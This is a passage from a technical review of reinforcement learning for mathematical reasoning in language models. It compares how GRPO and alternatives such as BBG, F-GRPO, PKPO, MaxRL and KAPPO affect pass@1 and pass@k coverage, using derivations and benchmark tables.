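Computing K for a large model takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of the updates instead. They ran GRPO for 500 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems, with 64 problems per batch. Before training, they sampled four responses to each problem from the base model, then tracked the probability of the correct ones. The updates lowered that probability by growing amounts as training went on. Average pass@256 on four benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. Across pairs of checkpoints,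 a larger drop in the probability of earlier correct responses went with a larger drop in pass@128.

Each batch covers fewer than 1 in 600 of the problems, so nearly all of the measured effect is on problems outside the batch. But a response can become less likely without p falling, because the model may now solve the same problem in different words. The correlation with pass@128 is therefore more informative than the drop in response probabilities.

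Nguyen and colleagues also found a real case that resembles the invented example. Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes reason in ordinary language and sometimes write code. Before training, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on the Minerva benchmark. During training, the model gradually stopped using code on Minerva. The 7B model's pass@1 there rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

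*ReSI-Math* (2026) observed interference more directly by training on one problem at a time. In one stage, retraining on a problem the model had partly forgotten raised its score on that problem from 11 correct responses out of 16 to 16, while its score on a related family of problems it had already mastered dropped from 64 out of 64 to 23. Hundreds of consecutive updates on a single problem are an extreme case, however. Ordinary batches mix many problems, and their effects can partly cancel.

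*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) investigated why models never improve on some hard problems, and found little interference. Gradients from correct and incorrect rollouts were mostly aligned, both within a problem and across the whole batch. This makes interference an unlikely reason for a hard problem to stay unsolved. It is weaker evidence about lost coverage, because conflicts on a few per cent of problems could reduce coverage while hardly affecting the average alignment.

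### What happens to the lost problems

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) compared four trained models with their base models on 1,060 competition problems. None of the problems came from the training set of DeepScaleR-1.5B, one of the four trained models. Each model had 128 attempts per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per response. The two 7B models showed no statistically supported loss at any k. The two 1.5B models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, scored higher than their shared base model at the smallest k but about two percentage points lower at k = 128.

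Problems that were equally hard for the base model often had very different outcomes after training. The base model solved two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of its 128 attempts each. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Both results held when Yang split the 128 responses in half, so chance doesn't explain the difference. This is evidence against the simple account that training raises p on every problem above some threshold and lowers it on every problem below. In Yang's fitted models, success on hard problems improves on average.

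DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed to solve 33 problems that the base model had solved, or 3.1% of the set, and each solved about a dozen that the base model hadn't. Some of these changes are noise, since the base model had solved 16 of the 33 problems DeepScaleR failed only once. But noise alone wouldn't make the losses almost three times as numerous as the gains.

On the lost problems, the trained models typically settled on one wrong answer. It made up 51% to 58% of their responses, compared with 32% on problems of similar difficulty that they could still solve. In half of the cases, it was the base model's most common wrong answer too. Yang gave ProRL the start of a correct base-model solution to nine of these problems. ProRL produced no correct answers in 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and 44 in 256 attempts when given the first 4,096. In one case, it worked out the step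 that leads to the right answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to the usual wrong one. The failure therefore involves much more than the choice of an opening approach, which is all the invented example covers.

### How GRPO weights problems

Interference matters more when a few kinds of problem dominate the updates. GRPO's advantage formula determines how much weight each problem gets. For a large group, the identity that Bay and Yearick proved gives an average update of

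√(p(1 − p)) × (g₊ − g₋),

where g₊ is the average direction that makes correct responses more likely and g₋ is the same for wrong responses.

Let ∇p be the gradient of p, the direction that raises p fastest. It equals p × g₊. Probabilities always sum to one, so p × g₊ + (1 − p) × g₋ = 0. Together these give g₊ − g₋ = ∇p / (p(1 − p)), and the average update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

For a problem the model solves with probability p, a plain policy gradient uses ∇p. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives the problem a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). Dr. GRPO skips the division, so it gives every problem the same weight.

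The two forms of the update have led to opposite descriptions of GRPO. *MCPO* (2026) uses the first and concludes that GRPO emphasises medium-difficulty problems, because √(p(1 − p)) peaks at p = 0.5. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) uses the second and concludes that GRPO overemphasises very easy and very hard problems. Both descriptions are correct, because ∇p also depends on p. If a single logit separates the right answer from the wrong ones, ∇p is p(1 − p). The GRPO gradient on that logit is then 0.50 at p = 0.5 and 0.10 at p = 0.01, compared with 0.25 and 0.01 for a plain policy gradient. GRPO thus gives hard problems more weight than a plain policy gradient would, but its updates are still largest for medium-difficulty problems.

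With small groups, GRPO gives hard problems much less extra weight than the formula implies. A group contributes to training only if it contains both correct and wrong rollouts, which happens with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. Averaged over all groups, the weight on ∇p can't exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.65 for groups of eight.

| p | Weight in a large group | Average weight, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 |
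|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 99% |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 7.7% |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 2.6 | 0.8% |

In a run that passes over the training set 20 times, with eight rollouts per problem on each pass, a problem with p = 0.001 has an 85% chance of never producing a correct rollout if p stays the same. Updates on other problems can also lower its p during the run.

A problem with p = 0.99 gives a mixed group only 7.7% of the time, the same as a problem with p = 0.01, so GRPO mostly stops training on problems that the model solves almost every time. Bay and Yearick estimated from measured solve rates on the 215,608 problems in Big-Math that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the gradient that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulated training runs, GRPO improved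 the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them, so removing the division doesn't fix the neglect of hard problems.

GRPO's weighting is a reasonable choice for pass@1. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of training, that this weighting reaches a target success rate in the fewest updates for a fixed total weight. If the sampling needed to find correct rollouts on hard problems also counts, the best weighting favours those problems more strongly, roughly in proportion to 1/p. *MCPO* argues the opposite, that GRPO gives too little weight to problems the model usually solves, which makes it harder to consolidate partly learned skills. That may well be true for pass@1, but those problems can add almost nothing more to pass@k at large k.

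### Overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from how little those problems can add. The benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of pass@k,

k × (1 − p)^(k−1).

The derivative of pass@k with respect to p, the probability that a single rollout is correct, is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 256, this is 256 when p = 0, about 20 when p = 0.01 and less than a trillionth when p = 1/8. If a problem produces one correct rollout out of eight and p really is 1/8, its pass@256 is already within about 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Further updates on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but they can still lower p on other problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call such updates overtraining and argue that most updates in standard RLVR are of this kind.

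A group of eight rollouts is only a rough guide to which problems still need training, though. The model occasionally solves a problem with p = 0.001 by luck, so one success in eight doesn't prove that p is near 1/8. The pass@256 for such a problem is only 23%. At p = 0.05, pass@256 is almost exactly 1, yet most groups of eight contain no correct rollout.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 MATH training problems for 20 epochs (passes over the data), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems for which at least seven of the eight rollouts were correct rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. From epoch 5 onwards, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 72%. The table gives averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench, in per cent.

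| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

The first five epochs produced nearly all of the improvement in pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The last 15 raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6. Stopping after the first five would have avoided only about half of the decline in pass@256.

There is weak evidence that training also brought new problems within reach. On three held-out benchmarks with 976 problems in total, the base model failed to solve 265 in 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, and 38 after 20 epochs. Most were solved only once, and the base model might also have solved them in a second batch of 256 attempts. Only three of the 38 were solved five or more times, which is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for any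 one problem. After 20 epochs, the model also failed to solve 152 problems that the base model had solved, including 32 that the base model had solved at least five times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that an overall decline in pass@256 can hide new abilities. Their counts are consistent with this, but are much stronger evidence of losses than of gains.

In a further experiment, they sorted problems by the number of correct rollouts out of eight and updated the model on only one category. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with one, four or eight successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

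The experiment can't separate the effect of choosing hard problems from the effect of negative reinforcement. These runs used rewards of +1 and −1 without subtracting the group average, so a group of all-wrong rollouts still produced an update, which it wouldn't have under GRPO. Updates on problems with no successes therefore always made sampled wrong responses less likely, while updates on problems with eight successes always made sampled correct responses more likely.

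### Bayesian Boundary Gating and early stopping

Chen, Zheng and colleagues turned the derivative of pass@k into a training method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). Since p is unknown, BBG averages the derivative over all values of p, according to how well each fits the m successes observed in n rollouts. It treats all values as equally likely beforehand. The result is a weight for each problem:

u(m) = k × ∏ (n − m + j) / (n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1.

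With n = 8 and k = 16, the setting they used for training, the weights are as follows.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | 0 |

The formula gives small positive weights to problems with four or more successes, but BBG sets any weight below 0.09 to zero, which drops the problem from the update. Problems with no successes get the largest weight, so BBG needs a loss that lets the model learn from groups in which every rollout is wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues combined BBG with negative reinforcement, in which correct rollouts count 0.3 times as much as wrong ones.

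The table compares BBG with two simpler changes to negative reinforcement: stopping training early and skipping problems with at least six correct rollouts. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent.

| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Negative reinforcement, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
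| Stopped after 10 epochs | 75.6 / 96.0 | 37.3 / 74.9 | 37.6 / 78.3 | 10.2 / 56.7 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more correct | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG is the only trained model here that matches or beats the base model at 256 attempts on all four benchmarks. It leads by ten points on AIME 2025, which amounts to three problems, and essentially ties with the base model on the other three benchmarks. Its pass@1 is 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than that of full-length negative reinforcement on the three larger benchmarks. It is also lower than GRPO's, by 1.9 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on OlympiadBench.

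Early stopping gives much of the same benefit with a quarter of the training. After five epochs, pass@256 was within 1.5 points of the base model's on every benchmark, and pass@1 had made most of its gains. BBG had higher pass@1 than this checkpoint on every benchmark and equal or higher pass@256, but by less than two points outside AIME. BBG also saves little sampling, because it must generate eight rollouts for a problem before deciding whether to skip it. These results come from one training set, one 7B model and a single run per method, which is weak evidence for differences of one or two points.

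### SELF

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, chooses problems in a simpler way. It trains on a problem only if the model's greedy response, generated by taking the most likely token at every position, is wrong. It also adds a mass-covering KL penalty, KL(π_base ‖ π).

The table gives averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH500 and Minerva. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@k at the largest k tested, which was 256 on MATH500 and Minerva and higher on AIME.

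| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.5 / 77.5 | 23.8 / 78.1 | 9.7 / 60.6 |
| GRPO | 30.1 / 73.0 | 38.0 / 74.2 | 20.5 / 53.4 |
| SELF | 29.1 / 78.8 | 37.7 / 82.8 | 20.8 / 63.0 |

SELF's average pass@1 was within about a point of GRPO's on all three models, and its coverage at large k was higher than the base model's. This combination is better than BBG's, although the two studies used different training data and token limits. On Llama, two-thirds of SELF's lead over GRPO at large k comes from AIME 2025, where the model solved problems in fewer than 1% of attempts, so lucky guesses could decide the outcome. Because SELF changes both the choice of problems and the penalty, the comparison with GRPO doesn't show how much each contributes.

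### Focal weighting

Plyusov and colleagues keep every problem but shrink the updates on easier ones. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies all of a group's advantages by

(1 − share of correct rollouts)^γ.

The idea comes from focal loss, an image-recognition technique that reduces the influence of examples a model already classifies well. With γ = 0.5, the most common setting in the paper's experiments, a group with one correct rollout out of eight keeps 94% of its advantage, while a group with seven correct keeps 35%. In a large group, this setting changes GRPO's weight from 1/√(p(1 − p)) to 1/√p, which removes the extra weight on easy problems but keeps it on hard ones.

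They motivate the method with the chance that a group is mixed but contains no example of some rare correct solution. If the solution has probability t, this chance is

(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.4 and t = 0.01, the probability that a group reinforces common solutions without sampling the rare one is 47% with two rollouts, 91% with eight, 72% with 32 and 8% with 256. In very small groups, the rollouts often all receive the same reward, which leaves the model unchanged, while very large groups usually include the rare solution. This outcome is therefore most likely in groups of the usual size.

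The results for Qwen2.5-7B follow this pattern. The table gives average percentages for six mathematics benchmarks and, separately, for three benchmarks covering instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256. Runs used eight rollouts per problem unless noted.

| Method | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9 / 70.5 | 9.3 / 70.7 |
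| GRPO, 2 rollouts | 36.2 / 75.0 | 18.0 / 67.3 |
| GRPO | 37.3 / 64.1 | 17.1 / 55.9 |
| GRPO, 32 rollouts | 39.2 / 70.1 | 17.7 / 61.7 |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 37.8 / 69.2 | 16.4 / 57.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.2 / 72.0 | 19.4 / 60.0 |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7 / 73.8 | 17.9 / 68.3 |
| F-GRPO | 38.6 / 70.3 | 19.2 / 63.3 |

F-GRPO raised pass@256 in mathematics by 6.2 points over GRPO and also improved pass@1, whereas BBG lowered pass@1. Plyusov and colleagues found that pass@256 rose in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms (GRPO, DAPO and a related method called CISPO), by an average of 3.9 points in mathematics. Average pass@1 in mathematics did not fall in any combination.

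Much of the gain from focal weighting may come from smaller updates, because the weighting shrinks the average advantage. To test this, Plyusov and colleagues also ran plain GRPO with its learning rate reduced to match. This recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points in mathematics but only 2.0 of the 7.4 points on the other benchmarks, where the choice of problems seems to matter more. F-GRPO's coverage on those other benchmarks still stayed seven points below the base model's. Differential smoothing, which favours rare correct responses within each problem, preserved more coverage than F-GRPO on both sets of benchmarks, with slightly lower pass@1.

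Plain GRPO with two rollouts per problem had the highest pass@256 in mathematics of any method in the table, and its pass@1 was 1.1 points lower than with eight rollouts. It also uses the least compute, but small groups may not help in general. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with groups of 4, 8 and 16 rollouts and tested the models on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each. All of them fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than it by 4,096, with no clear benefit from smaller groups. A copy that Yang fine-tuned on written solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more problems.

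F-GRPO can shift effort towards problems the model occasionally solves in training, but, like GRPO, it can't learn from a group with no correct rollouts.

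## Training for several attempts instead of one

Bayesian Boundary Gating takes its problem weights from the derivative of pass@k. Other methods make pass@k itself the training objective, so a set of k attempts earns the reward if at least one is correct.

For a single problem, the chain rule gives the gradient of pass@k as

k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p,

where ∇p is the gradient of pass@1. The factor in front of ∇p is positive whenever p is below 1, so both gradients point in the same direction. Training on one problem alone would change the model in the same way under either objective, only at a different speed. With many problems the objectives differ, because the factor depends on p. For k = 16, it is 13.8 at p = 0.01, 1 at p = 0.17 and 0.0005 at p = 0.5.

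This weighting can reverse what the model learns about an approach that many problems share. Take the earlier example of a model that writes code on 30% of its attempts, where reasoning in words works better on 90 problems and only code works on the other 10. Moving one percentage point of attempts from words to code lowers pass@1 by 0.31 points. But it raises pass@16 by 0.07 points, because p is already 0.68 on the 90 problems and lowering it slightly has almost no effect on pass@16 there. Pass@1 training would therefore make the model stop writing code, while pass@16 training would make it write code more often.

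### Pass@K Policy Optimization

To train on pass@k, an algorithm has to turn a group of rollouts into advantages. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, do this by crediting each rollout with what it adds to the sets it could belong to. Their method, PKPO, works as follows:

1. Sample n rollouts for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and score them.
2. Consider every possible set of k rollouts. For each member of a set, subtract the best reward among the other members from the best reward in the whole set.
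3. Add up these differences for each rollout, divide by the number of possible sets, and use the result as the rollout's advantage.

When rewards are 1 or 0, a rollout improves a set of k only if it is correct and the other k − 1 are wrong. If c out of n rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k) and each wrong one gets 0, so the advantages can be computed without listing the sets.

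Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct and k = 4. There are 70 possible sets of four, and each correct rollout is the only correct one in 20 of them, so its advantage is 20/70, or 0.29. If 6 are correct, every set of four contains at least two correct rollouts. No rollout is then the only correct one in any set, so the group produces no update.

A simpler version of the formula, without the subtraction in step 2, gives each correct rollout in the example 0.50 and each wrong one 0.36. Both versions have the same average gradient, so the credit for wrong rollouts can't itself add exploration, although Walder and Karkhanis describe it as a way to encourage exploration. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) raises a different concern, that PKPO's estimators can overstate advantages, and proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero. In the example, PKPO's eight advantages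 average 0.07.

PKPO also handles partial rewards, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. In that case, it maximizes the expected best reward among k attempts, known as max@k.

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested the models on MATH, HumanEval (164 programming problems), and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

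| Model and test | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma, HumanEval | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 |

In mathematics and programming, training for pass@8 raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points but lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points. On ARC-AGI-1 it improved both scores by a wide margin, because ordinary training had stalled. During training, the ordinary Gemma run found a correct solution to only 12% of the training puzzles, compared with 84% for the run that targeted pass@8. When successes are this rare, giving them more weight helps the model repeat them, which gives it more correct solutions to learn from.

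An entropy bonus helped much less than PKPO. On MATH, the best of several bonus settings gave Gemma 20.9% at one attempt and 44.0% at 16. An earlier method that treats all 16 rollouts as a single set reached 44.8% at 16 attempts, below PKPO's 48.4%, even though it targets pass@16 directly. Walder and Karkhanis attribute this gap to noise in the earlier method's gradient, which PKPO reduces by averaging over many smaller sets.

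Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. Each further attempt must add less to pass@k than the one before it, yet the Llama model trained for pass@1 gained 0.1 points on HumanEval from its second attempt and 1.8 from the next two together. Noise of this size could explain a difference of a point, but not the main pattern. The evaluation also stops at 16 attempts, far fewer than base models usually need to overtake trained ones.

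### Pass@k Training

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO's advantage formula to sets of rollouts. The simplest version divides a problem's rollouts into sets of k and gives each set a reward of 1 if any member is correct. It then standardises the set rewards as GRPO standardises individual rewards, and assigns each set's advantage to every rollout in it.

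This version needs many rollouts to form enough sets. Drawing overlapping sets at random from the same rollouts solves that problem. With 32 rollouts, random drawing worked better than dividing them into separate sets, and its pass@k was about as good as that from dividing up 128 rollouts. The final version removes the randomness by calculating the average over all possible sets.

The group with 2 correct rollouts out of 8 has 70 possible sets of k = 4 rollouts. Of these, 55 contain a correct rollout, so the average set reward is 0.786 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Every set that includes a correct rollout succeeds, so a correct rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.786) / 0.41 = +0.52. A wrong rollout belongs to 35 sets, of which 25 succeed, so its average set reward is 0.714 and its advantage is (0.714 − 0.786) / 0.41 = −0.17.

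The next table compares the three rules. Each cell shows the advantage of a correct rollout, then the advantage of a wrong one. The learning rate sets the overall scale of each column, so the changes from row to row matter more than the absolute sizes.

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | GRPO | PKPO, k = 4 | Pass@k Training, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 / −0.38 | +0.50 / 0 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.29 / 0 | +0.52 / −0.17 |
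| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.06 / 0 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Within each group, Pass@k Training multiplies GRPO's advantages for correct and incorrect rollouts by the same factor, so it changes only how much the problem counts. The factor falls from 0.38 with one correct rollout to zero with five or more. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) shows that this adjustment implicitly maximises a transformed reward, which for large groups is arcsin(√pass@k). Because this reward increases with pass@k, Pass@k Training and PKPO have the same goal but use somewhat different weights.

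Chen, Qin and colleagues tested their method on Enigmata, a collection of logic, number and code-breaking puzzles. The table cells show pass@1 followed by pass@k, both as percentages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

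The 7B model benefited far more than the 32B model. On code-breaking puzzles, it scored 1.2% after pass@1 training and 96.9% after both stages, while the 32B model had already reached 95.8% with pass@1 training alone. As on ARC-AGI-1, the large gains came where pass@1 training had stalled. Elsewhere, pass@k training changed the result by one or two points. The second stage also adds more training, which may explain part of the improvement in the last row.

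In the simplest version, some wrong rollouts receive positive advantages, which could in principle explain the benefit. To test this, Chen, Qin and colleagues ran ordinary training but flipped 10%, 30% or 50% of the rewards for wrong responses to positive. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and they got worse still as more rewards were flipped. They also found that a larger k slowed training because it shrinks the advantages, but that a higher learning rate made up for this.

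Pass@k training kept token entropy higher and made the model's wrong answers more varied, while pass@1 training barely changed their variety. Chen, Qin and colleagues interpret this as better exploration. It could also mean the model learned to spread its guesses on problems it couldn't solve, which raises pass@k even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

### Maximum likelihood

The choice of k determines which problems training emphasises. Training for pass@16 almost ignores a problem once p reaches 0.5, although the model still fails half the time. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing k by maximising the average of log p over problems. This is the maximum-likelihood objective, which developers also use to train image classifiers.

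The gradient of log p is ∇p / p. Since 1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, and since (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p is the pass@k gradient divided by k, the gradient can also be written as

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The objective thus combines all values of k, and pass@1 training keeps only the first term.

This gradient, ∇log p, is easy to estimate. The gradient ∇p equals p × g₊, where g₊ is the average direction that makes correct responses more likely. Dividing by p gives ∇log p = g₊. An algorithm can estimate g₊ by summing the gradients of the correct rollouts and dividing by the number of correct rollouts, whereas a plain policy gradient divides the same sum by the total number of rollouts.

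A group with no correct rollouts contributes nothing to this estimate, so n rollouts recover only the first n terms of the series. Extra rollouts make the estimate less noisy, as in most reinforcement learning methods, but here they also move the objective closer to log p.

The practical algorithm, MaxRL, computes each advantage as (reward − mean) / mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 2 correct rollouts out of 8, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +3 and each incorrect one gets −1. Subtracting the mean reduces noise, but the longer version of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that it also removes one term of the series, so 16 rollouts give the first 15 terms.

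The table shows the average weight that each method puts on ∇p when it samples 16 rollouts per problem.

| p | Plain policy gradient | GRPO | Pass@16 | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.1 |

MaxRL weights hard problems much as pass@16 training does, but its weight never drops below 1, so the model keeps improving on problems it solves half the time. Its weighting is also close to the 1/p weighting that *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* recommended when the compute spent finding correct rollouts matters.

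Tajwar and colleagues tested how well MaxRL approximates maximum likelihood on image classification, where exact maximum-likelihood training is possible. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify ImageNet pictures, with a reward of 1 for the right label. An untrained classifier picks the right label out of 1,000 about once in 1,000 attempts. From that starting point, a plain policy gradient made no meaningful progress, even with 1,024 rollouts per picture, while MaxRL came close to exact maximum-likelihood training when it had enough rollouts. Successes were equally rare for both methods, so the difference came from how much weight each method gave them.

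On mazes and mathematics problems, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO and RLOO on both pass@1 and pass@k in every setting Tajwar and colleagues tested. In the best case, a model trained with GRPO needed 20 times as many samples to match one trained with MaxRL, given a perfect checker to pick the correct response. In the image experiment, the model starts with almost no knowledge, which favours MaxRL. A language model that already solves many of its training problems benefits less, because the two methods' weights differ little at p = 0.5.

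### Stronger regularisation on easy problems

Matrenok and colleagues ask what model pass@k training would produce if it ran to completion with a KL penalty. Like the pass@1 optimum, the best distribution multiplies the reference model's probability for each correct response by a constant factor. For pass@k, however, the factor is exp(1/β_eff), with

β_eff = β / ( k × (1 − p\*)^(k−1) ),

where p\* is the success probability at the optimum. Maximising pass@k with a uniform penalty is therefore the same as maximising pass@1 with a penalty that depends on the problem. Because p\* appears on both sides, finding it requires solving the equation

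k × (1 − p\*)^(k−1) = β × log( p\*(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p\*)) ),

where p_ref is the reference model's success probability. The equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. The table gives solutions for β = 0.2.

| p_ref | Pass@1 optimum | Pass@4 optimum | β_eff for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.40 |

On the easiest of the three problems, pass@4 makes the effective penalty seven times as strong, and p rises to 0.67 instead of the 0.99 it reaches under pass@1. On the hardest, the effective penalty is weaker than 0.2, and p rises further than under pass@1. The middle problem also gets a stronger effective penalty, even though the reference model solves it only once in 100 attempts, because the penalty's effective strength depends on how easy the problem is for the trained model. With k = 4, the effective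 penalty is weaker than β only if p\* stays below 0.37.

Training for pass@k therefore doesn't require sampling k responses at a time. Matrenok and colleagues' method, KAPPO, samples a fixed set of responses to each problem from the reference model before training and uses them to estimate p_ref. It then solves the equation for p\* and either multiplies the problem's reward by k(1 − p\*)^(k−1) or adjusts the penalty to β_eff. An ordinary pass@1 method can then run unchanged.

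The KAPPO paper applies its method to A\*PO (which needs only one new response per problem at each step), DPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse responses), and GRPO. For A\*PO and DPO, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on MATH and tested on AIME 2026, whose problems appeared after both models. With k = 1, the improvement over the starting model shrank as the number of attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually produced a smaller gain than k = 1 at one attempt but a larger gain at higher numbers of attempts.

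The GRPO version of KAPPO ran on programming problems, with partial credit for passing some of the tests. If rewards only marked answers right or wrong, standard GRPO would cancel KAPPO's multiplier when it divides by the standard deviation. With partial credit, KAPPO changes the relative sizes of the differences between rewards, and the division doesn't cancel that change. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model eventually caught up with the version trained for k = 1, while versions trained for larger k kept more of their lead.

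KAPPO's main advantage is that it needs less compute. On the hardest MATH problems, A\*PO with KAPPO performed about as well as PKPO at k = 2 and k = 4, but generated one new response per problem instead of k. Preparing the estimates of p_ref added at most 5% to training time. However, PKPO ran with n = k in this comparison, the smallest possible number of rollouts, and Walder and Karkhanis had found that its gradient is noisiest when k is close to n. PKPO might do better with more rollouts, though it would also need more compute.

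The estimates of p_ref are also least reliable on the hardest problems, where the method depends on small differences in p. A problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts will usually show no successes in a modest sample, so KAPPO can't distinguish it from one that the model solves once in a million.

### Pass@1 as a forecast

None of these methods distinguishes one wrong answer from another. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, argues that this is where sharpening does its damage, and that the fault lies in pass@1 as an objective. Fan divides the errors a model makes at a single attempt into four layers:

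- errors that disappear when the sampling temperature is lower
- errors that a majority vote over many responses removes
- errors on problems where the correct answer appears among the samples but isn't the most common
- errors on problems where the correct answer never appears

GRPO reduced errors almost entirely in the first two layers, while the third layer grew and the fourth stayed the same. This means GRPO made the most common answer more common even when it was wrong, and made less common correct answers rarer. This agrees with Yang's finding that when models stop being able to solve a problem, they usually settle on one wrong answer.

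Fan then treats the model's answers as a forecast. If the model gives answer a with probability q(a), this distribution is like a weather forecaster's list of chances, and the Brier score measures how good the forecast was. When a\* is the correct answer, the version of the score in which higher is better equals 2q(a\*) − Σ q(a)². Pass@1 is just q(a\*), so

pass@1 = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)².

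The Brier score is a *proper* score, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. The second term rewards concentrating on any answer, right or wrong.

For a single problem, this split alone doesn't explain why probability concentrates on fewer wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.3, and the remaining 0.7 shifts from several wrong answers to just one. The concentration term rises and the Brier score falls by the same amount. Pass@1 stays at 0.3, so maximizing it neither encourages nor discourages the shift.

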